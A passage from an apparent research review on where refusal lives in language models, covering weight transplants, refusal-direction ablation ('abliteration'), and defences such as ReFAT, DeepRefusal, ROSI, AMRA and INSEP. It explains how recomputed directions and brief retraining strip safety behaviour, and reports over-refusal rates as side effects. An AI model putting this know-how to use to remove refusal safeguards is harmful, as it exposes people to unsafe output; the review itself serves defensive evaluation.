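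The margins were tiny. These are the refusals out of 30 when they moved one block alone.

| Search | Layers 8–11 | Best other block |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen pair, TwinPrompt | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen pair, SGXSTest | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen pair, AdvBench | 10 | 9 |
| Llama pair, TwinPrompt | 2 | 1 |
| Llama pair, SGXSTest | 0 | 0 |
| Llama pair, AdvBench | 1 | 0 |

The block never won a search by more than one prompt. In two searches it tied on restored refusals, once at zero, and won because it produced more safe replies that weren't refusals. It also led in the 100-prompt test, by 13 to 11.

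The agreement is more persuasive than any of the margins, since random choices among seven or eight blocks would rarely pick the same one six times. But three searches on the same pair of models are not independent, and the Llama pair adds very little evidence, with 3 refusals from 90 prompts. The evidence suggests that layers 8 to 11 are slightly better than other blocks, mostly in one model.

The phrase "mid-network" in the study's title could also mislead, because layers 8 to 11 lie about a third of the way through both models. The five layers in the exact middle restored none of the 90 refusals in the Llama pair, and in the Qwen pair's larger test they did no better than the first five or the last five. In that Qwen test, the second half of the layers restored 44 refusals, while the first half, which includes layers 8 to 11, restored 24. So even in the model where layers 8 to 11 did best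 on their own, much of what mattered for restoring refusals was in other layers.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the position of the block fits the activation experiments. Removing a layer's refusal direction worked best at layer 12, where the residual stream already contains the output of layers 8 to 11. We would expect this if the weights that write the refusal signal come just before the layer where it is easiest to erase. But so few refusals were restored in that pair that the match could easily be a coincidence.

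### When more weights restore less refusal

Adding a block sometimes lowered the number of refusals. In the Qwen pair on TwinPrompt, the count rose from 7 with one block to 24 with six, but adding the last block lowered it to 19. Zong and colleagues found at least one such drop in five of the six searches and conclude that blocks can work against each other.

Most of these drops could be due to chance. The search keeps the highest of several noisy counts at each step, so the peak is probably slightly inflated, and the next count will tend to be lower even if the added block does no harm. In the larger test, the final step lowered the count from 64 to 61, which is well within sampling error. The drops from 24 to 19, and from 8 to 4 in the Llama pair on SGXSTest, are larger but are still only five and four prompts.

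The evidence for an interaction in the other direction is much stronger. In the Llama pair on TwinPrompt, moving the eight MLP blocks one at a time restored 3 refusals in total, while moving them all together restored 21. On AdvBench, the figures were 1 and 17. The toy model behaves the same way, because no layer writes enough by itself to reach the threshold. The middle five layers could therefore hold part of what the model learned and still restore nothing when moved alone.

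The same problem affects the search for a single most important layer. Within the block, Zong and colleagues single out layer 8, which alone restored 6 of 30 AdvBench refusals in the Qwen pair. Layer 9 alone restored 5, but the two together restored only 2. With counts this small, it is hard to tell an interaction between the layers from noise, and even harder to determine how much each layer contributes.

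### Predicting refusal from a fifth of the model

A different kind of study seems to place refusal in an even smaller part of the model. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) proposed that safety training gives a model an internal classifier that decides whether to refuse. To approximate it, they kept only the first few layers, took the activation at the last token of the prompt, and trained a small new classifier to predict whether the full model would refuse.

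Across five models and two datasets, the best of these classifiers reached an F1 score above 80% with as little as 20% of the model's layers. (F1 is high only if the classifier finds most of the refusals and raises few false alarms.) Refused and answered prompts were most clearly separated at a layer inside the model, and less clearly at the end. A possible explanation is that later layers add information about other tasks, which dilutes the separation.

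The result shows that refusal can be predicted well from the first fifth of the layers, but not that those layers store the decision. The new classifier was trained from scratch and could use any feature that correlates with refusal, such as an alarming topic. The full model may compute the decision in some other way, using weights in later layers that the classifier doesn't use.

Mishra and colleagues found that early layers barely track whether a particular model will refuse prompts that some models refuse and others answer. The new classifier probably uses those layers to identify the kind of request, which is enough to predict refusal when most requests are clearly harmful or clearly harmless.

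Noirot Ferrand and colleagues always started from the first layer, because later layers can't run properly without the output of earlier ones. Their method can show how many layers are enough for a prediction, but it can't separate the layers that contribute to refusal from those that only prepare the text for them.

### Refusal in models without attention

Evidence from other architectures limits how general any rule about attention and MLPs can be. State-space models replace attention with a running summary of the text, which they update at every token. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, looked for refusal directions in Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, RWKV-6 uses another form of recurrence, and Zamba2 combines state-space layers with attention.

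They rotated the refusal direction of Llama 3.1 8B into each model's activation space, using the same kind of rotation that Chang and colleagues used between pretraining runs. They then removed the rotated direction from the outputs that a model's layers add to the residual stream. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe reply.

| Model and where they removed the direction | Unmodified | Rotated direction removed | Random direction removed |
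|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, layer outputs | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, recurrent outputs | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space outputs | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention outputs | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, the borrowed direction worked about as well as the model's own direction, which gave 41.5%. The RWKV-6 result is less convincing because removing a random direction had more than half the effect.

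These experiments changed activations, so they don't show where behaviour is stored. But Falcon-Mamba has a direction that controls much of its refusal despite having no attention and no separate MLPs, so whatever safety training taught it must be stored in other kinds of weights. The MLPs' large share in Zong and colleagues' transplants therefore shows where refusal is stored in transformers specifically, and may reflect only where transformers have the most capacity.

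Falcon-Mamba also has an internal signal that researchers can use to identify harmful prompts but that the model doesn't need for refusal. This signal is the step size, which sets how strongly each token updates the model's running summary. A linear classifier could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using the step size alone, even when the two kinds matched in wording and length. But when Bosco and Srinivasan held the step size constant, refusal didn't change.

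They also found that, when they used a direction to defend Falcon-Mamba against a jailbreak, where they computed it mattered more than where they added it. With a direction computed from the layer's output, attack success was 6% whether they added it to the layer's output or to the residual stream. With one computed from the residual stream, attack success was 100%, mostly because the replies degenerated into repetitive text that the judge counted as compliance. A layer's output depends more directly on its weights than the accumulated residual stream does, but those weights may only be transforming something that earlier layers wrote.

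### What editing facts suggests about refusal

The same problem arose earlier in research on factual knowledge. Many researchers assumed that the layer storing a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, would be the best one to edit to change that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

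They used causal tracing to locate a fact. They added noise to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original MLP activations at a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. They edited the fact by changing a weight matrix in one layer's MLP so that the model would give a chosen false answer. They then asked whether edits worked better at the layers where tracing had found the fact.

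The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, success was slightly lower for facts that tracing had located there than for other facts.

The first of those percentages is hard to interpret because the average edit achieved more than 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variation. They write that many layers "could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and they suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several others have contributed.

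This reasoning also applies to refusal because it depends on the residual stream, which works the same way in both cases. Subtracting a vector at layer 12 of Llama-3 8B cancels the refusal signal regardless of which weights produced it.

The finding that facts can be edited in almost any layer applies less well to refusal. Shifting activations in the first eighth of the layers of Llama-2 13B or Qwen 2.5 14B left refusal intact. Refusal is also one general behaviour, while Hase and colleagues compared hundreds of separate facts within a model, each with its own tracing result. They tested only short English prompts and two fairly small models, neither trained to refuse.

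Truthfulness is a closer comparison to refusal, since both are general behaviours. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested an earlier method that uses classifiers to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and shifts their outputs towards those seen with true answers. When the shifts were computed from average activations, editing the selected heads worked clearly better than editing random ones. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, random heads often did just as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these edits each made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning could, though none of the five heads had stood out in the classifier test.

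An optimised edit can install a behaviour as well as reveal an existing one, so the random heads may have had nothing to do with truthfulness before they were edited. The same is true of the selected heads, which is why Wang and Veitch regard successfully editing them as little or no evidence that truthfulness is stored there.

The result is a reason to be especially careful when interpreting layer sweeps. A standard sweep relies on average activations, as the earlier truthfulness method did, so a layer's rank depends partly on how well averaging works at that layer.

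A direct test for refusal would run a layer sweep and a weight transplant on the same pair of models, then check whether the same layers score highest in both. None of these studies made that comparison. It would need several pairs of models, since peak layers shift even between tests of one model. It would also need transplants large enough to restore more than a handful of refusals.

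## Does protecting the vulnerable layers make refusal robust?

Developers could defend refusal by protecting one layer if safety training stored refusal there, but the evidence does not identify a clear layer to protect. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published "safety layers", and when Gu and colleagues trained models against noise at particular layers, the peak layer often moved. The defences discussed here instead try to change how refusal works across many layers.

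Any defence that changes a model's weights can also change its refusal direction, but an attacker who has the defended model can recompute the direction and repeat the layer sweep. Researchers who test a defence only by removing the original model's direction may therefore greatly overestimate its strength.

### Learning to refuse without the direction

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) removes the refusal direction from a model's activations while training it to refuse. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) started from evidence that prompt-based jailbreaks have a similar effect. In three models, four kinds of jailbreak moved activations away from the refusal direction. Resetting the component along that direction to its usual level for harmful requests made the jailbreaks succeed far less often.

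A model that could refuse without this component should therefore resist both jailbreaks and ablation. To build one, Yu and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests while removing each layer's own refusal direction on a random share of them. They recomputed the directions every four steps because training changes the activations. They also trained the model to answer ordinary requests, with nothing removed.

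They then attacked the trained models by setting the component along each layer's direction to its average for harmless prompts. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over three judges.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The second column shows that additional refusal training explains only part of the gain, and almost none of it in Llama.

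The measured side effects were small. MMLU scores changed by less than a point. On XSTest, the set of harmless prompts that look risky, Mistral's answer rate fell from 92.4% to 88.4% after training, but ordinary refusal training had the same effect. The other two models' rates changed by half a point or less. However, the training data included 150 other XSTest prompts, so over-refusal could be worse on prompts of a different kind.

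Yu and colleagues don't say in the main text whether they recomputed the directions on the defended models before attacking them. Their attack closely resembles the disturbance used in training, since both act on each layer's own direction at that layer. The standard attack uses a sweep to choose one direction and removes it everywhere, so the results don't show how well ReFAT resists that attack.

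### Removing the direction at random

DeepRefusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, uses the standard sweep before training to choose a single direction $\hat{r}$, then keeps it fixed. During training, it removes the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens:

$$h_t^{(l)\prime} = h_t^{(l)} - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat{r}\hat{r}^\top h_t^{(l)}$$

Here $h_t^{(l)}$ is the activation for token $t$ at layer $l$. The switches $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the direction is removed only where both are 1. With $p = 0.5$, the setting Xie and colleagues preferred, it is removed at a quarter of all positions on average, so refusal can't depend on the direction being present at any particular layer. Some training examples also start with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply, which trains the model to refuse after it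 has begun to comply.

Xie and colleagues tested both the original model's direction and one recomputed on the defended model. Their results for Llama 3 8B at different values of $p$ show why both tests are needed.

| $p$ | Attack success, original direction | Attack success, recomputed direction | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
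| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At $p = 0.3$, a test with the original direction would suggest that the defence had nearly solved the problem, while a recomputed direction still worked on almost three-quarters of harmful requests. Raising $p$ to 0.5 closed the gap, and going further mainly increased over-refusal. (The main results give 0.2% for the recomputed direction at $p = 0.5$, instead of 3.3%, but the difference is small.)

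The defence was less reliable in Llama 2 7B. The original direction never worked, but the recomputed one succeeded on 36.9% of requests, compared with 90.4% before the defence. In Gemma 7B, both directions succeeded on fewer than 2% of requests. For Mistral 7B, Xie and colleagues do not report testing a direction recomputed on the defended model.

Recomputing the direction doesn't always make the attack stronger, though. Xie and colleagues also tested circuit breakers, an earlier defence that disrupts the activations behind harmful replies. In Llama 2, the attack succeeded on 7.9% of requests with the original direction and 66.0% with the recomputed one. In Llama 3, it succeeded on 48.0% with the original direction and 1.2% with the recomputed one, so a careful evaluation has to try both.

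Xie and colleagues don't report how many of the harmless prompts the original models refused, so it is hard to judge how much DeepRefusal increases over-refusal. In Llama 3, training with the random removal produced 8.5 percentage points more over-refusal than the same training without it, though ordinary refusal training produced even more, at 39.5%. MMLU scores stayed within a point of the originals. Scores on MT-Bench, which grades open-ended conversation out of 10, fell by 0.38 to 0.95 points across the four models.

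These experiments also cast doubt on part of ReFAT's design. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, an attack using a recomputed direction still succeeded on Llama 3 75.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% when they used a separate fixed direction for each layer. They found that directions computed during training were unstable and often failed the standard addition and removal tests. Training with a faulty direction may never have required the model to refuse without its real refusal signal. Xie and colleagues tested a variant of DeepRefusal, not a full replication of ReFAT, so their findings don't refute Yu and colleagues' results.

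### Longer refusals

Another defence changes the refusals that the model learns to write. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction. They trained three models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with longer replies that gave a neutral overview of the topic, refused, and explained the ethical reasons. The training data also included 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers.

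Their test did repeat the sweep on the defended model. They computed candidate directions for every layer and template token, removed each one, and kept the candidate that reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. The table shows the results of removing that direction.

| Model | Requests refused, original model | Requests refused, defended model | Coherent replies, defended model |
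|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

The refusal figures come from a judge that labelled replies as safe or unsafe, so an evasive or broken reply could count as a refusal. But most replies were coherent, and a second judge gave refusal rates of 89% to 95% for the defended models, so the defence clearly resisted this version of the attack.

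The reason is less clear. Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that longer refusals spread the signal over several directions. They found that ablation reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts by 38% in the original Qwen 1.5B, but by only 13% in the defended version. That fits their explanation, but we would see the same result if refusal still depended on one direction that the sweep had failed to find.

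Before any attack, the training lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which is an important gap because an overly cautious model would also score well on their safety test.

### Strengthening the direction

Rank-one safety injection (ROSI) takes the opposite approach to ReFAT and DeepRefusal by making the existing refusal direction stronger. The same group introduced it in another paper, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), *Turning the Spell Around*. It needs no training, only a change to each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

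$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^\top$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the refusal direction that a layer sweep selected, $\bar{w}$ is the average of the matrix's rows, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. For an input $t$, $\bar{w}^\top t$ is the average of the entries in $Wt$, the matrix's output before the edit. If that average is 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the edit adds 1 unit along the refusal direction.

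ROSI worked best on models that had refused less reliably. Yi 6B went from refusing 81.3% of harmful requests to refusing 99.5%, and Llama 3.2 1B went from 79.5% to 92.7%. Jailbreaks from WildJailbreak had succeeded 90.7% of the time against Qwen 2.5 7B, and this fell to 36.7%.

Two of the nine models answered noticeably fewer everyday requests. Qwen 2.5 0.5B fell from 98.6% to 91.4%, and Llama 3.2 1B fell from 99.2% to 95.9%. The other models changed by less than two percentage points. The requests came from Alpaca and were mostly far from anything dangerous, so the test probably understates how often the models refuse harmless prompts that look harmful.

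Most capability scores barely changed, but TruthfulQA scores rose in all nine models, by 0.7 to 2.9 points. Ablation lowers TruthfulQA scores, so the two results together are further evidence that the refusal direction also affects how models respond to popular misconceptions.

Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test whether ROSI resists ablation. If an attacker removes the same direction from the edited matrix, the added term disappears:

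$$(I - \hat{s}\hat{s}^\top)W' = (I - \hat{s}\hat{s}^\top)W + \alpha\,(\hat{s} - \hat{s}\hat{s}^\top\hat{s})\,\bar{w}^\top = (I - \hat{s}\hat{s}^\top)W$$

This follows because $\hat{s}$ has length one, so $\hat{s}^\top\hat{s} = 1$. The attacker gets exactly the same result as from the unprotected matrix. A direction recomputed on the edited model might differ a little from $\hat{s}$, but there is no reason to expect this to give much protection. ROSI is better understood as a defence against harmful prompts.

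The method can also partly restore refusal in models whose developers deliberately trained it away. In Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B, safe replies to direct harmful requests rose from 65.8% to 100%. But one set of role-play jailbreaks still worked 82.3% of the time, compared with 90.3% before.

### Tests on defended models in 2026

Defences built to withstand retraining do not necessarily withstand ablation. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two such defences in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, including SEAM, which aims to make harmful retraining damage the model's ordinary abilities. Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM gave harmful replies to at most 2% of requests before ablation, and to between 73% and 96% on three test sets afterwards.

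Those rates count success at any layer, so they overstate what a single attack achieves. With one attack configuration chosen in advance using other prompts, the rates were 58% on BeaverTails, 84% on AdvBench and 8% on HarmBench. So SEAM offered some protection against a single attempt on HarmBench, but little on the other two sets. Kuo and colleagues proposed ART, a method that adds simulated ablation to training, and it reduced attack success by 10 to 20 percentage points.

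AMRA, a defence described in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026), is meant to make the refusal direction harder to find. It replaces the refusal signal with random vectors and adjusts later layers to respond to these as they did to the original signal. Truong recomputed the direction on the defended models and scored how strongly they still tended to refuse. In Gemma 2 9B, ablation lowered the score from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defence, and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it. The defence gave only partial protection, and it cut accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic problems from 56% to 34%.

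AMRA's drawback was much smaller in Llama 3 8B, but that test is less informative. The undefended model kept more than half of its refusal score after ablation, although Arditi and colleagues had removed nearly all refusals from the same model. Truong's attack was probably weaker than theirs, so the defence had less to prevent.

The broadest comparison is by Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*. They applied seven defences to eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, then ran five attacks. If an attack used a layer sweep, they repeated the sweep on each defended model. They scored harm from 0 to 1. A second score combines safety with coherence, directness, over-refusal and retained MMLU accuracy, and higher is better. The table shows averages for some of the defences.

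| Defence | Harm after standard ablation | Harm, average of five attacks | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| ReFAT | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| ART | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| AMRA | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

The combined score is needed because a broken model can look safe. AMRA's harm score on Gemma 2 2B was 0.007, but only 17% of the model's replies directly answered the question.

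In tests by Brugere and colleagues, ReFAT did worse on average than no defence, unlike in its original results. But they were presenting a rival method, and had retrained ReFAT on different models using its published default settings. ReFAT still beat the undefended model on the combined score in three of the eight cases, including a later version of the Mistral 7B that Yu and colleagues had used. Its protection may therefore depend heavily on the model and the training setup.

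INSEP, Brugere and colleagues' own defence, trains a model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference-in-means direction. In a defended Llama 3.2 1B, that direction separated the two kinds of prompt no better than chance. Another direction still separated them almost perfectly, but removing it did not stop refusal. Here too, harm can be read from a direction that refusal doesn't depend on.

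INSEP's lead also calls for some caution. The attackers' prompts largely overlapped with the kinds of prompt used to train the defence, although a check with a separate set gave a similar result. The main tests repeated the sweep over layers but not over template tokens. When Brugere and colleagues also swept over tokens, the worst-case harm for INSEP on Llama 3.2 1B was 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. A version trained at five token positions reduced this to 0.13. They did not test attackers who optimise to find a new direction in the defended model, and they left DeepRefusal, extended refusals and ROSI out of the comparison.

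### Retraining the defended model

An attacker can still retrain the weights under all these defences. Brugere and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B with 100 steps of training on harmful examples. INSEP's harm score was 0.15 under the strongest ablation attack but 0.72 after retraining, close to the undefended model's 0.73. The other six defences scored between 0.71 and 0.79.

This isn't surprising, because training a model to refuse even with one direction removed blocks one way of removing refusal, while retraining can change any of the weights. Wei and colleagues had already found that retraining could weaken refusal even with the weights most relevant to safety frozen. These defences also leave the model's harmful knowledge largely in place, so an attacker only has to stop it refusing.

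Developers could combine these defences with safeguards against retraining, but Kuo and colleagues' results show that each kind of resistance needs its own test. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that safeguards against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues.

### What the defences are still worth

A defence can be useful without making open weights tamper-proof. Most people who use a model through a website can change only their prompts, and some of these methods make prompt-based attacks less successful. ReFAT cut the success rate of machine-optimised suffixes on Llama 3 8B from 27.1% to 13.3%. On the same model, DeepRefusal cut the success rate of attacks that disguise requests as computer code from 87.1% to 0.2%, but with DeepRefusal on Mistral 7B, these attacks still succeeded 73.5% of the time.

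Defences can make open-weight models harder to attack. Standard ablation needs a few hundred prompts and no training, while retraining needs suitable examples and more computing power. But retraining a one-billion-parameter model for 100 steps is a small obstacle, and only one person has to do it, because everyone else can download the altered copy once it is published.

Testing before release may be more valuable, because a developer who repeats the sweep on a defended model can learn that the protection has failed while there is still time to improve it or withhold the weights. Brugere and colleagues found that the most damaging attack differed between defences, so a single test could miss the main weakness. Defences also need to be in place before release because, as Truong points out, an attacker who already has the unprotected weights can keep using them.
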